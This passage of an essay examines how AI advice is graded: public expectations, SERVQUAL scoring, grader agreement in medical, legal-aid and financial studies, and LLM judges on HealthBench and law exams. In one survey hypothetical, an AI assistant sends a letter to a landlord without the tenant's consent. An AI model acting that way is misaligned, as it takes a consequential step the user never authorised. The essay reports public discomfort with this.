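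Experts' expectations can also go out of date. Cheong and colleagues based their sample responses on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and several participants worried about AI inventing court cases. The researchers expected that concerns about the technology's abilities would change as it improved. They also found that experts who used AI more were more open to detailed, personal answers. The objections about confidentiality and liability are more durable, because a better model doesn't make a conversation legally privileged or give the user anyone to sue.

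### The public's red lines

The Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales, commissioned a much larger study of the public, *AI in Legal Services* (Keating and Gosling, 2026). Keating and Gosling first interviewed five experts, then held discussions of a few hours each with a total of 60 people in London, Manchester and Cardiff. Another 40 people took part in an online community for two weeks, and 1,000 answered a survey in February and March 2026.

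Long discussions and surveys complement each other. Participants in a discussion have time to learn about the subject and change their minds, so by the end they may want things that an ordinary user has never considered. Keating and Gosling describe the survey as a "cold read", which is closer to how most people approach a chatbot. A survey can also show how common a view is, but respondents have to choose from the answers provided.

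In one hypothetical case, an AI assistant notices that a landlord's proposed rent increase appears illegal. Asked what the assistant should be expected to do next, 57% of respondents said it should warn the tenant and provide a draft letter to review, and only 18% expected it to send a letter itself. In the story, it sends one without asking, and the landlord drops the increase. People were relieved by the result but deeply uncomfortable with how the assistant achieved it, an objection that a grader looking only at the outcome would have missed.

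From this, Keating and Gosling drew five "red lines", which they describe as non-negotiable for the public. They also rated the gap between each expectation and what is realistic. The last column of the table covers whether someone grading a single written answer could check each expectation.

| Red line | Gap | Can a grader check it in the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| A minimum guarantee of accuracy | High | Partly, by checking the law in that answer |
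| No consequential action without informed consent | Medium | Only if the system can act for the user |
| Human oversight | Medium | Partly, if the answer refers the user to a person |
| Accountability and redress for harm | High | No |
| Protection of users' safety | High | Partly, through warnings about risks |

The report's summary lists the fifth red line as protection of personal information, but a later chapter lists it as safety in general. The two versions would lead to quite different criteria. Most of the red lines concern the company behind the answer at least as much as the answer. For example, a chatbot could give perfect advice about a deposit, but the user could still have nowhere to complain when its next answer was wrong.

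Keating and Gosling rated the accuracy gap "high" because a guarantee of accuracy would be difficult to define, expensive to meet and largely outside current regulation. They didn't grade any answers, so the gap ratings don't measure how accurate AI answers are. The Legal Services Board (2026) published the report alongside a review of 234 documents, which identified almost no standards written specifically for AI legal tools that consumers use directly.

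The survey sample matched the population of England and Wales by age, gender, ethnicity and region, but everyone in it had used legal services. According to the Board, about 32% of adults with a legal problem get no professional help. These people have the most to gain from a free chatbot, and they may be more willing than the panel to accept one without human oversight.

### Subtracting expectations from perceptions

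Marketing researchers have a formula for turning expectations into a score. It grew out of *A Conceptual Model of Service Quality and Its Implications for Future Research* (1985), in which Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry studied banks, credit cards, stockbrokers and repair firms by interviewing 14 executives and holding 12 focus groups with customers. Customers in every banking and brokerage group raised privacy as a central concern, but the executives rarely mentioned it. That is a good reason to ask customers what they expect instead of relying on the provider's guess.

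The customers judged a service by comparing it with what they had expected. One man was annoyed that his bank wouldn't cash a paycheck dated a day ahead. Another member of the group explained that the law prevented it, and he replied that nobody at the bank had told him. The bank had made the right decision, but he saw only that it was badly explained, and he gave the bank a poor rating.

Three years later, Parasuraman, Zeithaml and Berry (1988), in *SERVQUAL*, turned this idea into a questionnaire. They wrote 97 pairs of statements. In each pair, one statement measured what customers expected of firms of that type, and the other measured how they perceived a particular firm. Customers rated both from 1 to 7. After testing the statements on several groups of customers and dropping those that fitted poorly with the rest, the researchers kept 22 pairs. The score for each pair is:

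Q = P − E

Here Q is perceived quality, P is the rating of the firm's performance and E is the rating of what the customer expected. A negative score means the service fell short of expectations.

Suppose two users ask the savings question and rate their answers on the same scale. One expects a 6 because they think a financial adviser should ask about rent and emergencies, while the other expects a 3 because they think a free chatbot need only do the arithmetic.

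| User | Expected (E) | Perceived (P) | Score (P − E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| Second | 3 | 4 | +1 |

The first user rated their answer higher than the second user did, 5 against 4, but its score is two points lower. A user who expects a 7, the top of the scale, can give a score of at most 0, which is below the second user's +1. A company could also improve its scores by persuading people to expect less, without changing its advice.

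The subtraction does have a purpose. Some people give high ratings to everything, and subtracting one of their ratings from another removes part of that habit. A score of −1 also tells a provider that a customer is disappointed, which a 5 out of 7 does not. But if the same user rates two answers against the same expectation, the expectation drops out of the comparison:

(P₁ − E) − (P₂ − E) = P₁ − P₂

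The same is true on average if researchers randomly assign users to one answer or the other, because the two groups should then have similar expectations. The subtraction therefore changes the ranking mainly when the groups started with different expectations, as the two users did here. Subtracting can also add noise. If each rating has an independent random error with a variance of 1, the error in the difference has a variance of 2.

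Critics have proposed dropping expectations from the score. *Measuring Service Quality*, a later marketing paper, tested a score based on performance alone and concluded that it may measure service quality better. Under that approach, the first answer scores 5 and the second 4, which is the order most people would expect.

The critics have the better case when the goal is to compare answers, but they still measure performance as the customer sees it. In their 1985 paper, Parasuraman and colleagues listed competence among the qualities that customers may be unable to judge even after receiving the service. They suggested that customers rely instead on what they can experience, such as courtesy and communication. Dropping E from the formula does not solve this problem, which experiments with lay users have tested directly.

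### What people predict, want and are owed

The second user's 3 could mean that they think a free chatbot will be poor or that they think it only needs to be basic. Parasuraman and colleagues intended the second meaning. In their questionnaire, E stands for what a firm should offer, whereas researchers on customer satisfaction usually treat an expectation as a prediction. The earlier review of patients with chronic pain made the same distinction between deserved and predicted expectations.

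Researchers often blur normative and predictive expectations. In *The Delineation and Interactions of Normative and Predictive Expectations*, Meirovich and Little call the lack of a clear distinction fairly typical of the marketing literature. In medicine, researchers seemed unable to agree on what an expectation was, so Sunol and Thompson reviewed 18 journals in *Expectations as determinants of patient satisfaction*.

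*Roles of Normative and Predictive Expectations in Evaluation of Pharmacist Consultation Services* reports an experiment in which researchers separately varied what patients thought a pharmacist should do, what they thought the pharmacist would do, and how well the pharmacist performed. Each factor had two levels, which made eight groups. The two kinds of expectation played different roles in patients' evaluations, so a questionnaire that simply asks what someone "expects" may mix two separate influences.

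The Legal Services Board's survey shows that a standard based on people's predictions could accept answers they consider unacceptable. Keating and Gosling asked people what they would expect from a free employment rights assistant in England and Wales. Only 52% expected it to use the law of England and Wales alone. Another 24% thought it might include some law from other English-speaking countries, and 15% expected a mixture. An answer that relied partly on American law would have matched the predictions of a substantial minority. Yet in discussion, participants found it unacceptable for a tool to use irrelevant foreign law.

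What people think they deserve is a better starting point, but they can ask for too much or too little. Professional standards of care separately define what a client is entitled to expect. In negligence law, an adviser must usually show the skill and care of a reasonably competent member of the profession. Under an English test dating from 1957, a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepts, as long as the practice has a logical basis. Doctors can therefore disagree without being negligent, and a fair grader of the savings question would likewise accept more than one careful answer.

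The law takes more account of the patient in judging warnings. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court held that doctors must take reasonable care to tell patients about material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should realize that this particular patient would. Graders could similarly judge a recommendation by what competent professionals accept, and its warnings by what a reasonable user would want to know before acting. The risk of eviction for withholding rent would easily pass the second test, as would the risk that a card company withdraws the user's credit.

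Users of AI systems may not be entitled to expect the professional standard. One of the lawyers in the workshops held by Cheong and colleagues pointed out that professional rules and liability for negligence cover even a lawyer's informal suggestions. But people who use an AI legal tool directly may have neither professional oversight nor an established complaints process. In the Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*, chief executive Richard Orpin describes a gap between what people "reasonably expect" and the protections they have. A grader can still apply the professional standard to an AI answer, even where a court might not.

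A standard of care also avoids the problem with the two users' scores, because an adviser owes the same competence to a client who expected a 3 as to one who expected a 6. But the standard is a minimum, designed to decide whether an adviser is liable. If two answers to the savings question both meet it, a grader using only that standard has no reason to prefer the one that explains much more clearly what to do next.

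## What studies of human doctors, lawyers and financial advisers showed

Medical schools, legal aid funders and financial regulators had to choose between checklists, overall judgments and clients' opinions long before anyone graded AI answers. Some of their studies could also check whether a measure gave higher scores to more experienced people, a check that is hard to arrange for AI models. An experienced family doctor should interview patients better than a medical student does, so a measure that scores the student higher is probably flawed.

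### Checklists and overall ratings in medical examinations

Medical schools commonly test students with an objective structured clinical examination, or OSCE. Students move between stations, and at many they interview an actor playing a patient with a particular illness. An examiner can tick off items on a checklist, such as "asks about sleep", or rate how well the student handled the interview overall.

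Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, used both a checklist and overall ratings to grade 14 senior medical students, 14 family medicine residents (doctors still in training) and 14 practising family doctors. Each candidate had two 15-minute interviews with simulated psychiatric patients. The family doctors, the most experienced group, got the best overall ratings but the lowest checklist scores.

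The usual explanation is that checklists reward thoroughness, while experts need fewer questions. A student who doesn't yet know which symptoms matter asks about all of them, and each question earns a mark. A doctor who has seen the illness many times may recognize it after a few answers and skip questions that could no longer change the diagnosis. On a checklist of 20 questions, a student who asks 16 scores 80%, even if they can't interpret the answers, while a doctor who asks nine and gets the diagnosis right scores 45%. *The challenge of creating new OSCE measures* (Hodges, McNaughton and colleagues, 2002) then studied videotaped interviews by the same three groups, because better measures would require an objective account of how experts' interviewing differs from novices'.

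Both scores also have less flattering explanations. The students had probably practised for this kind of examination more recently than the family doctors. Examiners could often have guessed which candidates were experienced doctors, which may have raised the doctors' overall ratings.

Later research is more favorable to checklists. In one study, internal medicine residents in four successive years of training took a nine-station examination on three occasions. Checklist scores and ratings rose equally with experience at 13 of the 27 stations, and ratings alone rose at only one. But residents are still in training, and the shortcuts may appear mainly afterwards. Ilgen and colleagues reviewed 45 studies in 2015 and concluded that the evidence for checklists was stronger than critics had thought.

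Checklists have also moved from simple yes-or-no items toward key features and grouped items, which can have different weights, as Homer, Fuller and colleagues describe in *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE*. PRBench's rubrics resemble these newer checklists, since an answer loses far more for missing a critical point than for missing a refinement. The 1999 result therefore doesn't apply to them directly.

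A doctor with 15 minutes also has to give up one question to ask another, whereas a language model can be more thorough simply by writing more. OpenAI's length adjustment addresses this problem.

### Explicit criteria in reviews of patient records

Doctors try harder in an examination than in everyday practice, so researchers also grade ordinary care from patients' records. Brook and Appel compared several ways of doing this in 1973. When reviewers used explicit criteria for what the doctors should have done, they found that 2% of patients had received adequate care. When reviewers used their own judgment of how the patients had fared, they rated care as adequate for 63%.

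The use of a list explains only part of that gap, because the methods also differed in what they judged, with one looking at the treatment and the other at the result. Suppose a hospital does not give its patients a clot-dissolving drug they need. A reviewer with a list fails every case, but many patients may recover anyway, and a reviewer who looks only at results will pass those. Defenders of the 2% figure make this argument, and it is a good one if the list's criteria rest on sound clinical evidence.

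The pass mark can affect a doctor's grade as much as the list of criteria does. A doctor who remembers each of 20 recommended steps 90% of the time, independently of the others, completes all 20 for only about 12% of patients. A reviewer who requires every step would judge that doctor's care inadequate in most cases.

Long lists also contain items that are irrelevant to a particular patient. *Physician Preference for Criteria Mapping* (1978) describes an alternative, the criteria map, which directs the reviewer to the criteria that apply to the case. Scores from this method correlated with outcomes for emergency department patients with chest pain. Writing a new AI rubric for each question is a similar approach, but a list written for one question is hard to adapt to a long conversation in which the user reveals a new fact halfway through.

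*Advantages and Limitations of Explicit Criteria* makes a different case for lists. Anyone can check whether written criteria are reasonable, but a reviewer without them has to be trusted unless they explain their reasons in detail. Choosing who writes the criteria matters at least as much as choosing the reviewers, because careless mistakes in a rubric can distort the grade of every model tested with it, while a reviewer's mistakes affect only the cases they see.

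### Legal aid files in England and Scotland

The English legal aid system moved from checklists toward professional judgment. Its auditors at first used "transaction criteria", which listed the information and steps that a competent lawyer's file should contain in each area of law. According to LAG, a British legal publisher, auditors could not use these criteria to assess the quality of the legal advice. A housing file with the tenancy agreement, the eviction notice and a letter to the client could satisfy the auditor even if the letter gave the wrong deadline.

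Peer review replaced them. Experienced lawyers now read a sample of a firm's files and grade them on a five-point scale, whose middle grade is "threshold competence". Sherr and Paterson, in *Professional Competence, Peer Review and Quality Assurance*, report that trial and error suggested about 20 criteria was best, since a longer list leaves reviewers time for fewer files. One of the English criteria asks how legally correct the advice was.

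Reviewers also give each file an overall mark. In Scotland they base it on professional judgment instead of averaging the marks for individual criteria. LAG's *Getting through a peer review* describes the English process as a professional's opinion, not a tick-box exercise. Reviewers there consider whether they could pick up the file and run the case. Peer review therefore combines a generic rubric with an overall judgment, and its record can't be used to judge how well either would work alone. The method is still in use, and the Legal Aid Agency's *Updated Peer Review Quality Guides and Criteria Sheets* announced revised criteria for five categories of law in August 2026.

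According to a submission by the University of Strathclyde, where Paterson works, to REF 2021, an assessment of British university research, Paterson and Sherr found peer review clearly better than the alternatives they tested. These included cost, client satisfaction, outcomes and "model clients" (actors with an invented legal problem). The submission doesn't name transaction criteria among the alternatives, so the case against those criteria seems to rest on what they left out, not on a trial of both methods on the same files.

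Reviewers in Scotland read 7,122 civil files in the first cycle, which ended in 2006, and second reviewers marked some of them again. Sherr and Paterson report that the two reviewers gave the same overall mark in two-thirds of cases and agreed on whether the file should pass in over 85%. Chance could account for much of this agreement. About 10% of files failed, 80% got the middle mark, and 10% got a mark above threshold competence. Two reviewers who assigned marks at random in those proportions would agree on the mark 66% of the time (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) and on pass or fail 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Chance agreement would be lower if the double-marked files were more varied than the rest, but it is still easier for reviewers to agree when most files pass.

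In a Scottish pilot on criminal cases, reviewers disagreed partly because they treated missing records differently. When a file contained no record of a step, one reviewer marked the criterion "can't assess", while the other gave the lawyer the benefit of the doubt if the step seemed unimportant. This problem mostly disappears with a chatbot, because the transcript contains everything it told the user.

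Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003), in *Contesting Professionalism*, compared peer reviewers' grades with clients' opinions. They studied 143 organizations doing legal aid work in England and Wales between 1997 and 1999. Of these, 43 were not-for-profit agencies staffed almost entirely by nonlawyers, and nearly all the others were solicitors' firms. The results below come from 837 clients and 718 files.

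| Measure | Solicitors | Nonlawyer agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Clients who rated the service excellent or very good | 70% | 76% |
| Clients who rated it poor or very poor | 13% | 8% |
| Files graded above threshold competence | 24% | 41% |
| Files graded below threshold competence | 25% | 25% |

Clients and reviewers both favored the nonlawyers, but the preference was much less clear among clients. It was only borderline statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for other influences, such as the type of case and whether the client won money. The reviewers' preference remained significant after similar adjustments. The comparison is between groups, so it doesn't show whether the clients with the worst files were the least satisfied. Only 28% of the clients who received the questionnaire sent back a usable reply.

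Clients noticed how their advisers treated them. Among the nonlawyers' clients, 69% gave the top rating for attention to their emotional concerns, compared with 56% of the solicitors' clients. Moorhead and colleagues considered clients' views important but thought they revealed very little about whether the advice was correct. They couldn't have tested this with their questionnaire, because it covered only matters that a client could reasonably assess. Clients probably focus on service because many assume that any lawyer knows the law and that the law gives clear answers. If so, it would not occur to them that one lawyer's advice might be much worse than another's.

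The reviewers knew whose files they were reading, which could have biased their grades. But all seven were solicitors, so professional loyalty would more likely have raised other solicitors' grades than nonlawyers' grades.

The researchers also sent model clients to 45 of the organizations, and reviewers assessed the advice the clients received. This time the nonlawyers' advice raised more concern, although the difference wasn't statistically significant. Volunteers often handled first interviews at these agencies, while the files mostly recorded specialists' work. Grades for an AI system could similarly depend on whether the grader sees its first reply or a whole conversation.

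### Clients' ratings of poor financial advice

*REP 279 Shadow shopping study of retirement advice* (2012), by the Australian financial regulator ASIC, compared clients' and experts' opinions of the same advice. ASIC collected 64 examples from people aged 50 to 69 who had looked for an adviser on their own initiative. The advisers didn't know about the study. ASIC staff graded each example against benchmarks developed with a 12-person group that included representatives of the industry, the financial ombudsman and consumers.

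ASIC rated 3% of the 64 examples (two) good, 58% adequate and 39% poor. Among the clients, 86% thought they had received good advice, and InvestSMART, an Australian investment site, reports that 81% trusted it "a lot".

The gap between 86% and 3% exaggerates the disagreement between the clients and the regulator, because they meant different things by "good". ASIC graded advice "adequate" if it had good elements but significant weaknesses, and a client could fairly call some of that advice good. It is harder to explain why clients called poor advice good, since that advice lacked the reasonable basis that Australian law required. If 86% of all 64 clients called their advice good, only nine did not, so at least 16 of the 25 clients who received poor advice must have called it good.

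Professional Planner's *Consumers can't tell good advice from bad* (2012) reports that clients relied on whether the adviser seemed trustworthy and appeared to ask the right questions. Interviews also suggested that they hadn't properly read the advice documents. Paying attention to the questions was sensible, since in 15 of the 16 cases where ASIC found that the adviser had investigated the client's circumstances poorly, the advice as a whole was poor. But clients couldn't tell when an adviser had failed to ask an important question.

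Financial advice can fail by the client's own standard without the client knowing. InvestSMART's *Financial advisers don't make the grade* (2012) describes a client who had enough money for retirement and asked for a less risky portfolio. The adviser put most of the money into shares and property, but the client believed that the risk had been reduced as requested. This example shows why some advisers were unconvincing when they objected that the client's opinion matters, not ASIC's.

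Critics questioned whether a sample of only 64 could support general conclusions. ASIC's earlier survey of pension advice, carried out in 2005 with a random sample of clients, was much larger. Money Management reported that 16% of its 306 examples broke the legal requirements. Only 5% of clients were dissatisfied, according to Money Management's *Industry stakeholders welcome ASIC's verdict*. Neither survey shows how the clients' finances turned out.

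Some causes of the poor advice may not apply to AI systems. Advisers in the 2012 study recommended their own company's products in almost three-quarters of the cases where they recommended new or replacement products, and some earned commissions. A chatbot that sells nothing has no such conflict of interest. Its users also judge the written answer, whereas the clients in ASIC's study had met the adviser and may barely have read the document. But a chatbot can sound trustworthy too. It can also ask about income, debts and rent in a few seconds, and those questions would have reassured many of those clients regardless of the advice that followed.

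## How far expert graders agree, with and without a rubric

Some of the earliest evidence on how much a grade depends on the grader comes from American law schools. Klein and Hart (1968), in *The Nature of Essay Grades in Law School*, put the same one-hour question into contracts exams at 16 schools and collected five answers from each. Professors graded all 80 answers on a five-point scale. According to Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of research on grading legal answers, there were 17 professors and they had no scoring guide.

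The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor, which is only moderate, and 0.96 for the average of all the professors. The higher figure follows from the lower one by the Spearman-Brown formula, which predicts how reliable marks become when several graders' marks are averaged.

Write T for the variance between essays and E for the variance from one professor's errors, so that the ICC for one professor is r = T ÷ (T + E). Averaging the grades of k professors leaves T unchanged. If the errors are independent, some cancel out, and their variance falls to E ÷ k. The reliability of the average is therefore:

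R = T ÷ (T + E ÷ k)

Setting T + E to 1 makes T equal to r and E equal to 1 − r, which gives the usual form:

R = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For 17 professors with r = 0.58, the reliability of their average grade is 9.86 ÷ 10.28, or 0.96. Two professors would reach 0.73 and three would reach 0.81, but passing 0.9 would take seven. Few exam boards or benchmark developers can pay for seven experts per answer.

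The formula treats anything that shifts the professors' grades in the same direction as a real difference between the essays. Longer answers got higher average grades (a correlation of 0.56), as did answers in better handwriting (0.25). The longer answers may have deserved their higher grades. *The Nature and Correlates of Law School Essay Grades* (Linn, Klein and Hart, 1970) found that high grades went with writing about the major issues and arguing both sides, which takes space. Handwriting is harder to defend as a reason for a higher grade, but averaging more professors' grades wouldn't remove its influence.

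### Point schemes in German law exams

German graders often have a model solution but no instructions on how many points each part is worth. Hufeld, in *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note*, had 23 graders mark 15 scripts from beginners' exams in administrative law under those conditions. Each script got 15 or 16 grades. German law grades run from 0 to 18, and 4 is a pass. On average, the highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart, so a script that failed with a 3 from one grader might get a 9 from another. The gap between extremes tends to grow with the number of graders, but Hufeld also estimated that only 42% of grades would fall within a point of the script's average.

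Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2026), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, tested whether a points scheme makes graders agree more, using 16 scripts from a mock exam in Munich. Eight graders used the scheme, which gave points for each part of the solution, and a table for converting the total into a grade. Six others had only the model solution. Nagl reports a spread of 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it, a reduction of 44%.

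The scheme set how much each issue counted and how many points were needed to pass. Without it, two graders could agree that a student had handled half the issues well and still disagree about whether half was enough. Graders using the scheme still had to judge how well the student had handled each issue, which probably explains much of the remaining spread.

This was one exam with 14 graders. A smaller spread also isn't always an improvement, because a scheme that pushes every script toward the middle of the scale will bring the grades closer together without making them any better at separating strong scripts from weak ones.

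Other studies in Nagl's survey suggest that criteria improve agreement only as far as they settle the questions graders disagree about. Agreement among three Thai bar examiners was 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, but 0.75 where the grading rules were explicit. A British project found that shared criteria made law marking consistent only when markers also had a process for checking their marks against each other. The attorneys in JudgmentBench agreed only moderately when they graded with rubrics.

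In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues, 2025), software split 150 answers about contracts into single points, and lawyers graded each point. Their agreement on correctness rose from 77% to 88%, but their agreement on relevance barely changed, from 53% to 54%. Splitting an answer makes its facts easier to check, but the lawyers still have to judge which facts the client needs. A case-specific rubric would list those facts.

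### Where doctors split on HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the largest study of experts applying written criteria, analyzes 60,896 marks that 186 doctors gave when OpenAI was checking HealthBench. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, which doctors marked as met or not met. There were only 34 criteria, each of which several doctors had agreed on. The doctors still disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases.

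The doctors marked a criterion as met 77% of the time, and random marks at that rate would disagree in 35% of cases (2 × 0.77 × 0.23). Cohen's kappa measures how far graders improve on chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

For these doctors it is roughly (0.775 − 0.646) ÷ 0.354, or 0.36. That figure is for a single mark. A HealthBench score adds up many marks, so some disagreements cancel out.

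Borgohain and Mariathas attributed 2.4% of the variation in the marks to some doctors being stricter overall than others. Most were about equally strict, and removing the votes of seven outlying doctors lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

The criterion accounted for 15.8%, which means that answers met some criteria much more often than others. A criterion that is hard to meet can still be easy to judge, and the criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in whether doctors disagreed. Doctors disagreed slightly more about criteria phrased as value judgments than about factual ones. Better drafting would therefore have removed little of the disagreement here. It might help more with criteria that one expert wrote for one question, since those have had less scrutiny than these 34.

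The remaining 81.8%, the residual, is the variation that the doctor's general strictness and the criterion's general difficulty don't explain. It includes differences between answers, because Borgohain and Mariathas's model has no term for the individual answer. If one answer tells a patient with chest pain to call an ambulance and another doesn't, they should get different marks on the same criterion, and the model puts that difference in the residual. Borgohain and Mariathas are therefore too pessimistic when they interpret the residual as noise, meaning that doctors react differently to the same case and that one doctor might mark the same case differently on another day.

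The disagreement rate gives a rough estimate of how much of the residual is noise. With marks coded as 1 and 0, the variance between two doctors' marks on the same case is half the disagreement rate, or about 0.11. That is about 62% of the total variance of 0.18. Subtracting the 2.4% due to differences in doctors' general strictness leaves about 60% for noise. The rest of the residual, about 22% of the total variance, reflects real differences between answers.

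### Missing facts and borderline answers

Doctors had separately tagged some of the conversations by the kind of uncertainty they contained, which covered 8,526 cases.

| Conversation | Cases on which doctors disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Graders disagreed 28.0% of the time when context was missing and 13.2% of the time when nothing was uncertain, an odds ratio of 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had practically no effect on disagreement (odds ratio 1.01).

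Doctors probably disagree about answers to incomplete questions because they fill in the missing facts differently. Suppose a parent asks about a fever without giving the child's age. A doctor who pictures a newborn will fail an answer that recommends rest and fluids, while a doctor who pictures an eight-year-old may pass it. When the research is unsettled, both doctors know this and can agree on whether the answer makes that clear.

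The analysis doesn't test this explanation, and the criteria may also have contributed to the disagreement. Doctors disagreed most often on criteria about seeking more context (30% of cases), and these criteria matter most when context is missing. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

Benchmark designers could still reduce disagreement by adding the child's age to the question, but real parents often leave it out, so the question would be less realistic. A criterion such as "asks how old the child is" leaves the question unchanged and gives doctors less to guess about.

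Graders also disagree about borderline answers. A doctor has to mark a criterion as met or not met, even if the answer half meets it. Suppose the criterion is "tells the user to seek emergency care" and the answer says to see a doctor soon, or go to hospital if the pain gets worse. Two doctors may agree about what is wrong with that advice but differ slightly on how much is enough to meet the criterion, and so give opposite marks.

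Borgohain and Mariathas found 1.9% disagreement on answers that passed more than 94% of the time and 38.5% on those that passed less than half the time. They conclude that doctors agree about clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. The figures support this better for good answers, because the group below half includes both clearly bad answers and near misses. Part of the pattern is arithmetic, because they calculated quality and disagreement from the same marks, and an average near 50% requires many splits. When they left out the marks for the case in question, quality explained 3.0% of the variation instead of 8.3%.

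The biggest limitation is that 94.1% of the cases had exactly two graders, so a disagreement doesn't show which doctor holds the unusual view. A 22.5% disagreement rate could arise if about 13% of doctors dissented from the majority view on each case, or if doctors were evenly split on 45% of cases and unanimous on the rest. A few more graders would settle nearly every mark in the first scenario, but adding graders wouldn't settle the marks for the evenly split cases in the second.

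No doctor graded the same case twice either, so the study can't separate differences between doctors from each doctor's own inconsistency. That inconsistency could be considerable. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked again at biopsies they had diagnosed as atypia, a borderline finding, and gave the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

### LLM judges with general and specific criteria

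On HealthBench, grades from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 matched doctors' grades about as often as doctors' grades matched each other, between 55% and 75% of the time in both comparisons. GPT-4.1 was given a specific criterion to check. Model judges given only general instructions usually match human graders less closely, as the table shows. Each row uses its own measure of agreement, so figures can be compared only within a row.

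| Answers graded | Measure | General criteria or none | More specific guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal health questions | ICC | 0.29 | 0.88 |
| Contract questions, company data | Correlation | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Contract questions, public data | Correlation | 0.02 | 0.70 |
| German criminal law exams | Weighted kappa | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| German public law exams | Weighted kappa | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| US law school finals | Correlation | 0.66 to 0.80 | 0.78 to 0.93 |

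The health result comes from Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google, who were testing their own method. The method falls between a generic and a case-specific rubric. For each question, a model picks the relevant items from one library of more than 100 yes-or-no criteria, which experts developed after reading 4,000 real queries. The judge it was compared with scored answers on general principles. Only one of the six experts who provided the human grades was a physician, so the 0.88 doesn't measure agreement with doctors.

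The contract results are from Enguehard and colleagues. Their judge had no rubric and split each answer into single points, as their lawyers did. More than 90% of the answers were fully correct, so the correlations depend heavily on a few wrong ones. They added 20 deliberately flawed answers to the public data, which may be why the correlation is much higher there. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now a very old model, and a current one would probably do better with general instructions.

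The exam results Nagl reports come closest to testing case-specific rubrics. In the US study, GPT-5 graded 205 students' scripts from four exams, with and without the professor's rubric. Its grades tracked the professors' fairly well even without the rubric. Having the rubric improved agreement, but scoring each element separately brought no further improvement. This suggests that the model benefited more from the professor's account of what a good answer contains than from using it as a checklist.

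In the German study, the specific guidance consisted of a model solution and a point scheme. This guidance lowered the agreement of GPT-5.1, a slightly newer model, so a rubric that helps one model may not help another.

### How much the reference answer contributes

A rubric often includes a reference answer as well as a list of criteria. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, separated the effects of the two using questions from Taiwanese national entrance exams. The judges were two inexpensive models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort. For 12 questions, they graded the same answers with the full rubric, with only the official answer, and with neither.

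The intraclass correlation (ICC) between the judges was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with the official answer alone. With neither, it fell to 0.628, and the scores rose by about 7% of full marks. A judge with the official answer only has to compare the response with it, but without it the judge has to solve the problem first. The judges could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question and a civics question that they could work out, but they did much worse on questions where they needed the official answer to check.

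Hufeld's graders also had a model solution, and they still differed by more than six points. In the German study of AI grading, GPT-5 gained more from the point scheme than from the model solution, and most from having both. These results are compatible with Lin's, because Lin tested only whether AI judges agreed with each other and used no human graders. Judges can agree with each other once they have the same idea of the right answer, but to match an examiner's grade they also need to know how much the examiner thinks each part is worth.

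Some parts of advice are facts that an official answer can supply, such as the deadline for replying to an eviction claim or the annual interest on a credit card. Lin's result suggests that a long list of criteria adds little consistency when grading these facts. Other parts, such as whether to settle a claim, are more like essay questions. Lin's judges gave essays by six writers nearly the same score however much guidance they had. The essays may have been equally good, but it is impossible to know without human grades.

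### When high agreement misleads

Researchers often compare a judge with the majority vote of several experts, but compare the experts with each other in pairs. This makes the judge look better relative to the experts. Suppose three attorneys and an LLM judge each mark 90% of criteria correctly and make their mistakes independently. Any two attorneys agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). The majority of the three is right 97% of the time, because it is wrong only when at least two attorneys misjudge the same criterion. The judge therefore agrees with the majority 88% of the time. This is six points higher than the agreement between two attorneys, even though the judge and the attorneys are equally accurate.

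Nagl reports that the judges for Legal Research Bench, a set of American legal research questions, reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached 0.64 with each other. The judges may be as good as an attorney, but these figures don't show that they are better, because the judges were compared with a majority and the attorneys with each other.

When the comparison is with an average grade, the reasoning behind Spearman-Brown gives a fairer target. If one grader's reliability is r, the expected correlation between a further grader and the average of k others is:

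r × √(k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r))

In BenGER, a German benchmark that Nagl helped to build, a judge's grades correlated 0.76 with the average of three human graders. By the formula, a fourth human would be expected to reach about 0.73, so the judge's lead is about 0.03. Comparing the judge's 0.76 with the reliability of a single human, 0.63, would overstate that lead as 0.13.

A better test leaves out one expert at a time, then compares both the judge and that expert with the remaining experts. The judge for LEXam, a benchmark of Swiss law exams, passed a test of this kind. But the three experts often disagreed, with a weighted kappa of only 0.49, so the judge could pass without agreeing closely with them.

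Even a fair comparison measures only agreement. Klein and Hart found that a student's law school admission test score and the length of the answer together correlated 0.68 with the professors' average grade. The fair figure to compare this with is one professor's correlation with the average of the other 16, which is only slightly higher at about 0.74, rather than the 0.58 between two professors. The test score and length come that close without using anything the student wrote about contract law, so they would be useless for finding an essay that is long, fluent and wrong.

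An LLM judge can fail in the same way even with expert criteria. In a Polish study that Nagl describes, a judge had an examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. It scored three AI-written judgments 85 to 90 out of 100, but the committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with scores of 8 to 37.

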